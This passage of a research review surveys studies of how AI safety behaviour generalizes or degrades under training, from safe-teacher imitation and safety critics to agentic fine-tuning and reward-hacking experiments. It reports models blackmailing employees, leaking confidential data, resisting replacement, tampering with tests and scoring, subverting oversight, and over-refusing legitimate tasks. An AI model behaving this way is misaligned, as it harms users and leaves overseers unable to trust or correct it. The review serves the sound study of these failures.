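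The difference comes from the disturbances each controller allows for. When A is small, the effect of each disturbance fades almost at once, so the unsafe controller needs to do little in any task. But the safe controller has to allow for repeated disturbances in the same direction, whose effects add up.

However, the Lipschitz constant describes only the steepest part of a mapping. In this example, the safe controller grows stronger as Q rises to A(1 − A) / 0.25, then stays the same. With A = 0.05, it stops changing at Q = 0.19. Tasks range from 0 to 1, so for about four fifths of them the safe controller does not depend on the task and would be easier to learn than the unsafe one. A higher Lipschitz constant makes large errors on new tasks possible, but it doesn't determine the average error.

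### Experiments with safe and unsafe teachers

Slutzky and colleagues therefore also tested the idea in simulation. They first estimated both Lipschitz constants for random systems with four or eight dimensions, using thousands of tasks for each system. The safe mapping was consistently steeper, including where the theorem's guaranteed ratio was below 1 and in systems that did not meet the theorem's assumptions.

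They then trained students to imitate safe and unsafe teachers in three settings.

The linear control experiment used a ten-dimensional system. In one version, the student received the task matrix Q and had to predict the teacher's controller. It trained on 64,000 tasks and was tested on another 16,000. In the other, the student received Q and the current state and had to predict the teacher's action. It trained on 800 tasks and was tested on 200.

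In the quadcopter experiment, a simulated drone had to fly to a target position, and each target was a separate task. One safe teacher avoided 25 forbidden cubes. Another had trained against an adversary that pushed the drone with a force of up to 20% of its weight. The unsafe teacher flew towards the target and ignored both dangers. Students learned from flights to 30 targets and were then tested on 10 others.

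A small language model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, learned to create and update records in customer relationship management (CRM) software through a text-based browser. Its teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5.2, whose prompt included safety rules for the safe version but not for the unsafe one. For example, the rules required the agent to notify the user before saving personal information and to warn the user before entering a phone number that did not have ten digits. Training used 24 kinds of task, and testing used 6.

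The table shows how far the students' behavior differed from their teachers', in percent.

| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear control, predicting the controller | Safe | 0.01 | 12.7 |
| | Unsafe | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Linear control, predicting actions | Safe | 0.02 | 40.2 |
| | Unsafe | 0.01 | 0.34 |
| Quadcopter | Safe (avoids cubes) | 0.006 | 1.4 |
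| | Safe (withstands pushes) | 0.007 | 1.9 |
| | Unsafe | 0.003 | 0.25 |
| Customer management | Safe | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| | Unsafe | 15.8 | 16.9 |

On training tasks, students copied both kinds of teacher about equally well. On new tasks, the error with a safe teacher was about 90 to 120 times the error with the other kind in linear control, 6 to 8 times for the quadcopter and 1.5 times in customer management.

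The appendices rule out the explanation that a safe teacher produces larger errors simply because it takes larger actions. For linear control and the quadcopter, the researchers divided each squared error by the squared size of the teacher's output. They report the results in hundredths of a percent, so 12.7% appears as about 1,266. This correction gives a lot of weight to moments when the teacher barely acts, because even a tiny mistake is then proportionally large. For customer management, the error is the percentage of actions that did not exactly match the teacher's, so the size of the actions doesn't affect it.

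The students sometimes differed in how well they did on the training tasks. In a 20-dimensional version of the controller experiment, the error on training tasks was 1.9% with the safe teacher and 0.5% with the unsafe one. That difference is too small to explain the gap on new tasks, where the errors were 14.6% and 0.5%.

### What imitation error measures

None of these errors measures how often accidents happen. A student drone can depart from its teacher's actions without entering a forbidden cube, and a small departure at the wrong moment can take it into one. The errors also don't separate safety from skill. A student of the safe teacher might avoid every cube on the way to a new target and then hover badly. Slutzky and colleagues measured imitation because safety requirements change how much reward an agent can earn, so comparing rewards would be misleading.

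The customer-management results give a hint about which actions went wrong. On the same tasks, the safe teacher took 2,673 actions and the unsafe teacher 2,349, so about 12% of the safe teacher's actions were additional, presumably warnings for the most part. Suppose a student got every additional action wrong on new tasks and copied the rest as well as the unsafe teacher's student did. Its error would be

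0.88 × 16.9% + 12% ≈ 27%

The measured error was 25.9%, so failures on the additional actions alone could explain the gap. However, a warning in slightly different words also counts as an error, so the student may have warned users more often than the error rate indicates.

Some of the difficulty may come from missing information. The student drone received its own state and the target position but no map of the cubes, so it had to infer their positions from flights to other targets. The student language model never saw the safety rules and had to work them out from examples. Some rules, such as the one that a due date must not precede a start date, applied to only one of the five record types, so there were fewer examples to learn them from. A student with a map or a list of rules might have done better on new tasks, and developers can often provide one.

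The theory also has limits, most of which Slutzky and colleagues acknowledge. It covers linear systems and disturbances, not forbidden states. It uses the Lipschitz constant as a surrogate for generalization and relies on earlier literature for the link between the two. Both the theory and the experiments consider only imitation, so they don't show what happens when an agent learns safe behavior by trial and error. There is good evidence that copying a safe teacher on new tasks can be harder than copying an unsafe one. The evidence is weaker for the researchers' broader suggestion that this difficulty is inherent in safety, because how hard the copying is may depend on what the student can see and has to learn.

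### Failure to generalize, not damage

The theorem is about safe behavior failing to carry over to new tasks, and it doesn't address whether experience harms safe behavior. The experiments don't test for that harm either, because they compare the students of two different teachers rather than a trained student with an untrained one.

Training in linear control and quadcopter flight probably helped compared with no training. The worst error in the table is 40%, while a network that always output zero would have an error of 100%, and an untrained network with random weights would be unlikely to do much better than that. Training probably helped in CoinRun too, since an untrained agent would rarely get past the obstacles to the coin. Similarly, a model that refuses harmful requests in chat but not when using tools may never have learned to refuse when using tools.

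A steep mapping could still make damage more likely if a small change to the network's weights affected safe actions more than ordinary ones. But the theorem covers changes in the task, not in the weights, and the researchers did not train their students on anything else afterwards.

### Learning about danger separately from the task

The students in Slutzky and colleagues' study had to learn which action was safe for each task. But many dangers are the same across tasks. A walking robot that falls over has failed whether its task was to walk slowly or quickly. An agent could therefore learn these dangers once and use that knowledge to filter its actions on every later task.

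Safe reinforcement learning, a field that studies how agents can learn without causing harm, often keeps danger separate from reward in this way. The usual model is a constrained Markov decision process, in which each step has a cost as well as a reward. The agent maximizes its expected reward under the condition that

E[ Σ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

where C is the cost of taking action a in state s, d is the limit, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later costs less weight.

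Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, reused such knowledge on new tasks by means of a "safety critic", a network that estimates how likely an action is to lead to a failure later on. Their method has two stages:

1. The agent practices an easier task in a setting where failures are tolerable. The safety critic learns from these failures, and the policy learns the task.
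2. The agent trains on a harder task, starting from the policy it has already learned. The critic now blocks any action whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold ε. If every action it considers is too risky, the agent takes the least risky one.

The critic learns from the equation

Q_safe(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) × γ × E[ Q_safe(s′, a′) ]

where I(s) is 1 if the agent has already failed and 0 otherwise, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The task's reward doesn't appear in this equation. The critic's estimates do depend on the policy that will act next, so Srinivasan and colleagues trained it on actions that the critic itself had filtered. Training it on reckless behavior would have made even cautious actions look dangerous.

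The researchers compared this method with an agent trained in the same two stages but without a safety critic. A simulated four-legged robot learned to run at 0.4 meters per second after practicing at 0.3. It fell in about 5% of attempts with the critic and about three times as often without. In a navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the agent with the critic fell into the lava 1% of the time. The method also worked despite some change in the physics, in a version of the running task where the robot's feet had more friction in the second stage.

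When a robot hand had to turn a cube further than it had practiced, the agent with the critic dropped the cube less often than any other method tested, but it did worse at the task than the agent without a critic. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the worse performance to excessive caution, which resembles over-refusal in a language model. The threshold ε controls this trade-off. In the lava task, the agent took a long detour when ε was 0.05 and went straight between the pits when it was 0.2.

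More recent work supports the idea that knowledge of danger can be reused. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) trained a model to predict how many steps away an agent is from an unsafe state. The researchers trained a simulated robot on a button-pressing task, then transferred both its policy and the safety model to a goal-reaching task without retraining the safety model. The robot learned considerably better than one that carried over only its policy, and it stayed within several different limits on safety violations.

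These results are evidence against the view that safety must carry over poorly, but they do not contradict Theorem 1, which concerns an agent that learns the whole mapping from task to safe action. Slutzky and colleagues recommend looking for representations of tasks and safety that simplify the relationship between them, and a separate safety critic arguably does this. However, neither experiment measures whether safety carries over as well as skill, because each mainly compares agents with and without reusable safety knowledge.

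### When the danger or the physics changes

A learned constraint helps only where it still describes the danger correctly. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that their agent stays within its risk limit throughout training on the new task, but the proof assumes that the critic's estimates are accurate and that the practice data cover the states and actions the agent meets later. An environment unlike the practice tasks is likely to violate the second assumption. Their practice tasks were similar to the later ones, and the definition of failure stayed the same.

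If the danger changes, for example because obstacles move, an old critic can be wrong. Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, say that current methods are hard to adapt to such changes. Their method learns separate representations of the environment's dynamics, rewards and costs. When the costs change, it needs to update only a single matrix of weights instead of the whole network.

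The source task also affects which knowledge is reusable. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026) proposes training a driving teacher in a simpler environment without the target task's rewards. The teacher learns basic driving and exploration there, then guides a second agent as it learns the target task. Leaving out those rewards could also prevent the teacher from mistaking whatever happens to earn reward for safe driving, a mistake similar to the one agents made in CoinRun.

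Changes in dynamics can be harder to notice than moving obstacles. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) trained agents to recommend insulin doses and meals to simulated people with diabetes. Patients respond differently to insulin because of bodily traits the agent cannot observe. The researchers tested eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms on three types of diabetes and three age groups. Policies that met their safety limits on the training patients often violated those limits on new patients.

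This is strong evidence that meeting a constraint in training does not guarantee safety elsewhere, but weaker evidence that safety carries over less well than skill. One of the main measures, the share of time a patient's blood glucose stays within a healthy range, reflects both the agent's skill and its safety. The two can get worse together when the agent misjudges how a new patient will respond.

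Retraining on each new patient would be risky because the agent might make dangerous recommendations while it learned. Adaptation can also make a policy worse, as in Deleu and Bengio's experiments. Kwon and colleagues added a "shield" that checks the agent's recommendations and leaves its policy unchanged. The shield uses a model to predict blood glucose after each of the most likely actions. The model adjusts to a new patient by using that patient's records to reweight glucose patterns it has already learned. If the model predicts that an action would take glucose too low or too high, the shield makes the agent much less likely to choose it. With the shield, time in the healthy range rose by 13–14% for two of the stronger algorithms.

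The shield also blocks all insulin and recommends fast-acting carbohydrates whenever glucose falls below 60 milligrams per deciliter, regardless of its predictions. The researchers switched off the predictive check between 60 and 80 because small errors in the model made the shield overreact and repeatedly recommend carbohydrates. In that range, the patient's safety depends on the original policy.

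## Fine-tuning experiments on agent tasks and safe behavior

Several teams have tested whether further training, even on harmless tasks, damages the safe behavior of language models. Their results seem to conflict, partly because the teams measured different kinds of safety.

### Harmless training on web and coding tasks

Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, trained language models to imitate records of agents doing ordinary tasks. In one set of records the agents used websites, and in the other they wrote and ran Python code. The researchers trained three open models on each set separately, and two commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemini-2.0-flash, on the coding set.

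The researchers tested every model before and after training, on harmless and harmful tasks of the same general kind. The harmful web tasks came from WebDojo, a set of mock websites they built, where users ask the agent to buy illegal goods, post abuse or upload illegal files. The harmful coding tasks came from the RedCode-Exec benchmark and included deleting a system file that stores user accounts. The harmless coding tasks were ALFWorld chores, which the agent carried out by writing code.

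The table gives percentages before and after training. The last column is the attack success rate divided by the share of harmful tasks that the agent did not refuse.

| Model and domain | Harmless tasks completed | Attack success rate | Refusal rate | Harmful tasks completed, of those not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, web | 2.42 → 22.42 | 23.81 → 61.90 | 31.75 → 7.94 | 35 → 67 |
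| GLM-4-9B, web | 5.45 → 16.97 | 26.98 → 53.97 | 3.17 → 4.76 | 28 → 57 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 3.03 → 7.27 | 14.29 → 57.14 | 3.17 → 12.70 | 15 → 65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 71.77 → 71.77 | 43.38 → 66.06 | 15.17 → 2.60 | 51 → 68 |
| GLM-4-9B, code | 22.58 → 72.58 | 63.29 → 72.39 | 13.70 → 1.48 | 73 → 73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, code | 70.16 → 85.48 | 58.33 → 86.02 | 6.02 → 3.10 | 62 → 89 |
| GPT-4o-mini, code | 41.12 → 70.16 | 30.09 → 41.96 | 40.05 → 37.01 | 50 → 67 |
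| Gemini-2.0-flash, code | 50.80 → 83.87 | 50.23 → 77.82 | 19.86 → 3.15 | 63 → 80 |

Attack success rose in all eight cases, but for different reasons. Of 63 harmful web tasks, Llama completed 15 and refused 20 before training, and completed 39 and refused 5 afterwards. Its attack success rate would have risen from 24% to about 32% if only its refusals had changed, and to about 46% if only its success on the tasks it did not refuse had changed. Llama refused much less often after training, but its better web skills account for more of the increase.

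After training, the other two models completed far more harmful web tasks and refused no less often than before. GLM-4's refusals went from two tasks to three, and Qwen2.5's from two to eight, though chance could explain much of that difference. These results show that the models became more competent, not that training damaged a safe disposition. The web agents' prompt told them to try their best not to reject the user's demands, which may be why both models rarely refused even before training.

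In coding, by contrast, GLM-4's attack success rate rose only because the model refused less. It completed 73% of the harmful tasks it did not refuse, both before and after training. All five models refused fewer harmful coding tasks after training, though the drop was only about 3 points for Qwen2.5 and GPT-4o-mini. The coding test has more than 2,000 tasks, so its results are more reliable than those from the web tasks.

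Some of the scores are uncertain because Hahm and colleagues report different ones in a later experiment. There, the fine-tuned Llama has a success rate of 84.3% on harmless coding tasks instead of 71.8%, and a refusal rate of zero on WebDojo instead of 7.9%. Llama became less safe at coding, but its success rate on the harmless tasks either rose by 12 points or didn't improve, depending on which coding score is right.

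A more important limit here is that the agents were always trained and tested for safety in the same domain, and on the web they also used the same set of commands in both. The experiment shows that training an agent on one kind of task can make it less likely to refuse harmful tasks of that kind, but not whether web training makes it less safe at a command line or in chat.

### The first words of a reply

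Before training, every refusal Llama gave on WebDojo began with "I cannot". After training, it gave much higher probability to words that begin an action, because every training example started with such words.

The model could apparently still recognize harmful requests. Hahm and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on its internal activations to distinguish harmful instructions from harmless ones. The probe's output still indicated harm when averaged over a harmful request, but it indicated a harmless request at the last token before the reply, where the model starts to choose its first word.

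This suggested a remedy that needed no further training. When the researchers made every reply begin with "I can't", Llama refused all the harmful web tasks, but its success on harmless ones fell from 22.4% to 10.3%. So they had another language model propose opening sentences, tested each on a few harmful and harmless tasks, and kept the best. With these openings, refusal rates rose by an average of 68 percentage points on web tasks and 45 on coding tasks, while success on harmless tasks fell by about 2 points. The protection was uneven, and Llama still refused only 36% of harmful coding tasks.

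### Safety training followed by helpfulness training

An agent can also cause harm by carrying out a legitimate request carelessly. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) studied this with ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks in which a language model simulates the agent's tools. In one task, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug but doesn't specify the amount. A safe agent would ask, but Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose and changed the patient's record.

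A separate evaluator model scores each attempt for safety and helpfulness, each from 0 to 3. Plaut removed every mention of safety from the instructions for scoring helpfulness, so an agent that completes the task recklessly can still get a 3 for helpfulness.

The original plan was to start with four open models that behaved safely and test whether helpfulness training made them less safe. But all four scored poorly on safety from the start, as did 15 other open models. They usually acted at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. The four models had already received safety training from their developers, so it seems that safe behavior didn't carry over to a new environment.

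Plaut therefore trained the four models on safety first and on helpfulness second. The method, direct preference optimization (DPO), takes two attempts at the same task and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. Each model trained on 72 tasks and was then scored on the other 72, by a different evaluator from the one that had scored its training data. The measure of interest is how much of the safety gain remained:

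persistence = (safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness training only) / (safety after safety training only − safety after helpfulness training only)

A value of 1 means that helpfulness training took nothing away, and 0 means that the model ended up no safer than if it had never had safety training. For Llama 3.1 8B, the scores averaged over the two evaluators were 2.39 after both stages, 1.50 after helpfulness training only and 2.46 after safety training only:

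(2.39 − 1.50) / (2.46 − 1.50) = 0.93

Persistence averaged 84% across the four models, both at the usual setting for how far DPO may move a model and at a looser one. Individual models ranged from 64% to 105%. When the order was reversed, only 4% to 11% of the helpfulness gain remained after safety training.

The next table averages the scores of all four models at the looser setting.

| Training | Safety | Helpfulness |
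|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 2.22 |
| Helpfulness only | 1.48 | 2.21 |
| Safety only | 2.39 | 1.48 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 2.24 | 1.62 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 2.13 | 1.58 |
| Both at once | 2.13 | 1.67 |

Safety may have persisted because the helpfulness training that followed was weak, which would make the 84% less reassuring. On average, helpfulness training alone did not make the original models more helpful. After safety training, it raised helpfulness by only 0.14 points, while safety fell by 0.15. Plaut doubts that helpfulness training was ineffective in general but has not ruled out that possibility.

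Safety and helpfulness also moved in opposite directions. When Plaut plotted each trained model's change from its original on both scores, the points fell close to a downward line (R² = 0.77, meaning the line accounts for 77% of the variation). The tasks don't require this trade-off. GPT-5.1, whose attempts were among the training data, scored well on both, and an agent can usually do so by looking up what it needs before it acts. None of the trained models learned to do this, even when training rewarded both qualities at once, but that training used far fewer examples (2,000 to 3,600 pairs, compared with more than 10,000 for either quality alone).

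### Why both studies can be right

Hahm and colleagues counted refusals of harmful requests. When a request is harmful, an agent that becomes more willing to do what users ask becomes less safe almost by definition. In ToolEmu, most requests are legitimate, and refusing can even be dangerous, as when a user asks the agent to send firefighters to a burning building. An agent can in principle become more helpful there and stay careful.

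The two studies also differed in where the safe behavior came from. Both used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, but Hahm and colleagues started from the developers' versions, which had to carry refusals over to web and coding tasks from whatever safety training they had received. Plaut's models had just practiced safe behavior in the environment where they were tested. In earlier experiments with robot agents and language models, skills practiced directly tended to survive later training better than skills picked up elsewhere, and the same may be true of safe habits.

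Finally, the training methods differed. Imitating successful agents gives a model no examples of holding back, while DPO compares good and bad attempts and limits how far the model moves from its starting point. Training Plaut's safety-trained models on Hahm and colleagues' web records and testing them in ToolEmu again could show which difference matters most.

### Training on one subject and testing safety on another

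Studies of chat models have tested whether training in one domain weakens safety in another. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that training on harmless math problems, sentence sentiment classification or code made attacks on two 7-billion-parameter models, LLaMA-2 and Mistral, succeed more often. The paper treats this loss of safety as forgetting.

Reinforcement learning may harm safe behavior less than supervised training does. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers improved reasoning without making models less safe. Similarly, in most of the results on skills, reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised training.

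However, a standard refusal test can miss the damage. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen and Llama models to answer factual questions with a search engine, then gave them harmful requests. Under normal conditions, their refusal scores were within one percentage point of the original models' scores. The researchers then used a simple trigger that made the models start searching before they could refuse. The original models became less safe too, but the trained models did much worse. They sent one harmful query after another, and in the worst cases their queries scored almost 70% lower on safety than the original models' queries.

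Yang and colleagues attribute this to the reward. A search query that closely matches the question helps the model find the right answer, while the original models often turned a harmful question into a safer query, for example about the legal consequences of a crime. Over 200 training steps, answers became more accurate as queries under the trigger became less safe. Adding a penalty for internal activations associated with harmful queries restored the original level of safety without lowering accuracy. The training questions were harmless and the safety tests were not about encyclopedia facts, so training on one kind of task made the models less safe on another, but only in a situation that may be rare in ordinary use.

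Harmful training data can also weaken safe behavior on subjects it doesn't cover. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) trained a coding model on three sets of 300 harmful examples, two about code and one of general harmful requests. The general set made the model more likely to write harmful code than either code set did. A developer therefore can't tell from the subject of the training data which safe behaviors are at risk.

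### Leaking secrets after training on tool use

*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (Dixit, 2026) comes closest to a test across agent environments. Dixit fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on about 1,000 synthetic records of agents using tools for routine work, such as analyzing students' quiz results. In the safety test, the model instead worked as a company's email agent with a goal that conflicted with the company's plans, and it had the chance to leak confidential information or blackmail an employee.

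Dixit compared several sets of records. In one, the agents sometimes did harm to complete their tasks, for instance by shutting down another program that was using the computer. For a second set, a language model removed those actions from the same records. Two other sets were harmless from the start, one written by Gemini 2.5 Flash and one by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. As a control, Dixit used ToolACE, a public collection of tool-use examples. The table shows how often each model misbehaved in 1,000 runs of each scenario.

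| Training data | Leaking (%) | Blackmail (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6 | 0.6 |
| ToolACE | 7.3 | 0.3 |
| Harmless from the start, by Claude | 11.0 | 0.3 or less |
| Harmless from the start, by Gemini | 15.5 | 0.3 or less |
| Harmful actions removed | 24.6 | 2.6 |
| Harmful actions included | 24.9 | 1.7 |

Training on harmless records more than doubled or tripled the rate of leaking but did not increase blackmail. Blackmail rose only after training on the records that contained harmful actions or had once contained them, and it stayed rare. Tool-use training doesn't always have a large effect, since training on the control, ToolACE, raised leaking by less than 3 points.

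Removing the harmful actions made almost no difference. Dixit concludes that the instruction to produce harmful behavior had affected the whole record, not just the harmful steps, in a way a filter could not detect. That is plausible, but the filter also deleted harmless steps, such as an agent checking its own permissions. The filtered records therefore differ from the originals in more than the harmful actions, including in their mix of tools.

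This is fairly good evidence that harmless experience with tools can make an agent less safe in an unrelated setting, but it comes from one model and one prompt per scenario. The damage was also narrow. Like the original model, the trained models scored zero for scheming, in which an agent secretly works against its developers. All the trained models got worse by similar amounts on broad safety benchmarks, so those benchmarks did not reflect the large differences in leaking. Scores on a test of general knowledge did not decline.

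### Carrying safe behavior from chat to agents

Safety training might also carry over from one environment to another. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) trained models to refuse harmful requests in text, without tools, and then gave them tools. Harmful tool calls fell by 20 points in Llama-3.1-8B, 55 in Hermes-3 and 62 in Mistral-Nemo-12B, and these three models still made at least 95% of their harmless calls. But two other models stopped using tools for harmless requests, and a third, Qwen2.5-7B, got stuck repeating the start of a tool call. Each result comes from a single training run.

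Safe behavior can also transfer between tools. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) set up several defenses using 55 tasks in a file system and tested them in eight other environments, including a database, a terminal and a shopping site. Without a defense, attacks on the agents succeeded between 41% and 63% of the time. One defense, MAGE, reduced this to between 16% and 34%, and the paper's own method did better than MAGE in nearly every comparison. Some of the defenses trained the model, while others gave it stored notes about safety.

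Anthropic found a gap in safe behavior between chat and agent tasks, and a way to narrow it. Its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed people in fictional tests like the one Dixit used. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations: safety training had accidentally rewarded such behavior, training for other skills had caused it, or safety training had not covered situations of this kind. They favor the third, because nearly all of the models' safety training had consisted of chats without tools. On this explanation, safe behavior had failed to carry over to agent tasks, and later experience need not have damaged it.

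The researchers' best evidence is that better safety data nearly eliminated misconduct even when it differed greatly from the tests. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on chats in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice. Misconduct fell from 22% to about 1% in three tests where the model itself faces the dilemma and has tools to act with. Training on about 10,000 examples of a model behaving well in situations very similar to the tests had reduced it only to 15%. Examples that also explained the reasons for good behavior reduced it to about 3%.

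Adding tools to the ordinary safety chats also helped, even though the model didn't need them there. The effect was small, but it suggests that a model can learn to associate safe behavior with incidental features of chat, such as the absence of tools.

Kutasov and colleagues also rule out damage from other training, because safety kept improving during later reinforcement learning. This part of their argument is weaker because that reinforcement learning used environments chosen to teach harmlessness, so it can't show what months of training on code and math would do.

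### Training on documents about AI

Another approach is to shape a model's behavior before it learns to chat or act. For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on varying amounts of text about AI systems. Adding documents in which AI behaves well cut the models' misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened this effect but did not remove it.

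OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested the same documents on a larger model, about the size of its o4-mini. Midtraining comes between pretraining and the training that turns a model into an assistant. One copy of the model was trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems that choose well, another on the same number about AI systems that choose badly, and a third on neither set. All three were then trained on math, coding and reasoning, partly through reinforcement learning. None had safety training, which might have hidden the documents' effect.

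The results depended on how closely the test resembled the documents. On multiple-choice questions about similar fictional situations, the copy trained on documents about good behavior did best and the one trained on documents about bad behavior did worst. The differences were smaller on questions drawn from a textbook. In most chat tests, these two copies did about equally well, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither set. In tests where the model acted as an agent, including coding tasks it could pass only by reward hacking, the three copies did not differ significantly on average.

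OpenAI suggests that documents about AI misconduct may make the subject more noticeable to a model, however the stories end. It also suggests that the 340 million tokens of text in its experiment may have been too few.

Other results make the second explanation less likely. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) got a large effect in agent tests with only 41 million tokens. They first trained models on documents discussing a model specification, a text that sets out how a model should behave and why, and then on simple chats that showed the same principles in practice. In tests where an email agent discovers that the company may replace it, harmful behavior fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Neither the documents nor the chats alone produced a reduction close to this size.

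Li and colleagues wrote their specification partly to discourage a model from protecting itself at others' expense, which is the behavior these tests are designed to elicit. The models therefore already had the principle they needed, even though the situation was new. Kutasov and colleagues likewise combined documents and stories about good behavior with later chat training, which cut blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the benefit of such documents lasted through reinforcement learning for harmlessness. OpenAI's models had no such training after the documents. OpenAI's result therefore shows that what a model reads about AI may not affect how it acts as an agent, but it doesn't show that such reading is useless when safety training follows.

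## Reinforcement learning experiments in which exploits are rewarded

In reinforcement learning, a model can sometimes earn reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the intended task. This is called reward hacking. For example, a coding model might tamper with the tests that check its program. In these experiments the training rewards misconduct directly, unlike harmless training, which can weaken safe behavior as a side effect.

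A model that learns to cheat in one environment might use the same exploits in others. It might also begin to pursue reward more generally by doing whatever it thinks will score well. Or it might become broadly misaligned, deceiving people or helping with harm even when this brings no reward. The best experiments also train a second copy of the model in the same environment with the exploitable flaws fixed. Any difference between the copies then comes from learning to cheat rather than from the extra training.

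### The same exploits in other environments

In 2026, two researchers trained the open models Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b in a varied set of coding environments with flawed scoring. Both models found and exploited the flaws without being told about them. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning before doing so.

The researchers then tested the models in held-out environments that worked differently from the training environments. In several of these, the trained models attempted exploits much more often than the original models and succeeded more often. In one environment, the task was to speed up calculations, and a model could cheat by using more processors than it was allowed. Cheating in this environment increased steadily as the models trained in the other environments, and it included methods the researchers had not expected. However, the models missed some flaws that the researchers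 had expected them to exploit every time, and they often stopped after trying the first exploit they thought of. The researchers concluded that the models had learned a set of tricks but had not learned to search persistently for flaws in a new environment.

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, reports a similar pattern. Its models trained in four "vulnerability games", each with a different flaw. In one, the model graded its own answers and was rarely audited. In another, its reward for a summary depended on a crude measure of word overlap. Exploits transferred between games in "structured but limited ways" and spread to other models trained on the cheating model's output. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* goes further, comparing the exploits to general skills.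 The paper's own wording better fits the uneven results for Kimi and GPT-OSS.

Skill at finding loopholes can transfer well when the target environment requires the same kind of search. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) trained a model to find loopholes in historical regulations, then tested it on invented ones. The best saved version beat a model trained directly on the invented regulations by more than 15 percentage points in the share of loopholes found. Picking the best version inflates the result, but the model clearly learned more than a list of known loopholes.

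Repairing the scoring may stop the cheating without removing what the model has learned. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model with scoring that three kinds of exploit could fool. Once the model was cheating about 40% of the time, they trained copies of it further under different rules. When they blocked two kinds of exploit, the model shifted to the third, which then made up 85–91% of its cheating. When they switched to accurate scoring, cheating fell to 3%. But when they restored the flawed scoring 80 steps later, cheating passed 25% again after 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

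### A general search for reward

A model can cheat often without aiming at reward, by repeating actions that have worked. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tries to distinguish this from reward-seeking, which it defines as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on what the model believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's work.

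The method changes those beliefs by training the model on synthetic documents, such as invented articles and memos that treat a claim as true. The researchers trained two copies of each model. For one copy, the documents said that the grader preferred a certain coding style and users preferred the alternative. For the other copy, they reversed the preferences. The measure is

gap = rate of the style when the grader prefers it − rate of the style when users prefer it

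A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the users'. The documents must describe a conflict between the two, because if they described only the grader's preference, a model might adopt it believing that users wanted the same thing.

The average gap was 33 percentage points for the original GPT-OSS 120b and 86 points for a version trained to reward hack. Reward-seeking can also grow when nobody intends to reward cheating. The researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning for capabilities, without safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. A later version broke it 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded completing the task, and 9% when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the rates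 were 40% and 24%. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) likewise links reinforcement learning to more cheating, by comparing closely related models on identical tasks.

The experiment with Kimi and GPT-OSS gives less evidence of a general drive to seek reward. Cheating increased most where the test resembled training or the scoring was easy to guess, whereas a general drive should have increased it fairly evenly wherever there was reward to gain. In a number-guessing game, both models took the most rewarded action when they came across it, but they rarely explored enough to find it.

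These findings are compatible because Højmark and colleagues told the models what the grader would reward, while models in the number-guessing game had to discover this themselves. Training on exploits may therefore make a model more responsive to rewards it knows about without making it much better at discovering new ones. Højmark and colleagues also caution that a model may seek reward in coding tasks but not in ordinary chat.

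### Broad misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on answers that contained insecure code without disclosing it. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this *emergent misalignment*, meaning broad bad behavior that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad behavior.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect with reinforcement learning in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for inaccurate answers in a single field, such as health or car maintenance, and it became broadly misaligned. Reward hacking had a narrower effect. A model from the o3-mini family that had learned to cheat on about 80% of coding tasks scored 0% on their main misalignment test. But compared with a copy trained under a stricter grader, it more often gave confident answers to questions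 that required tools it lacked, and more often removed safety checks that interfered with its objective.

Anthropic's study of its own production training found that harmful behavior spread more widely. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models in that study that learned to reward hack also cooperated with malicious actors and tried to subvert oversight.

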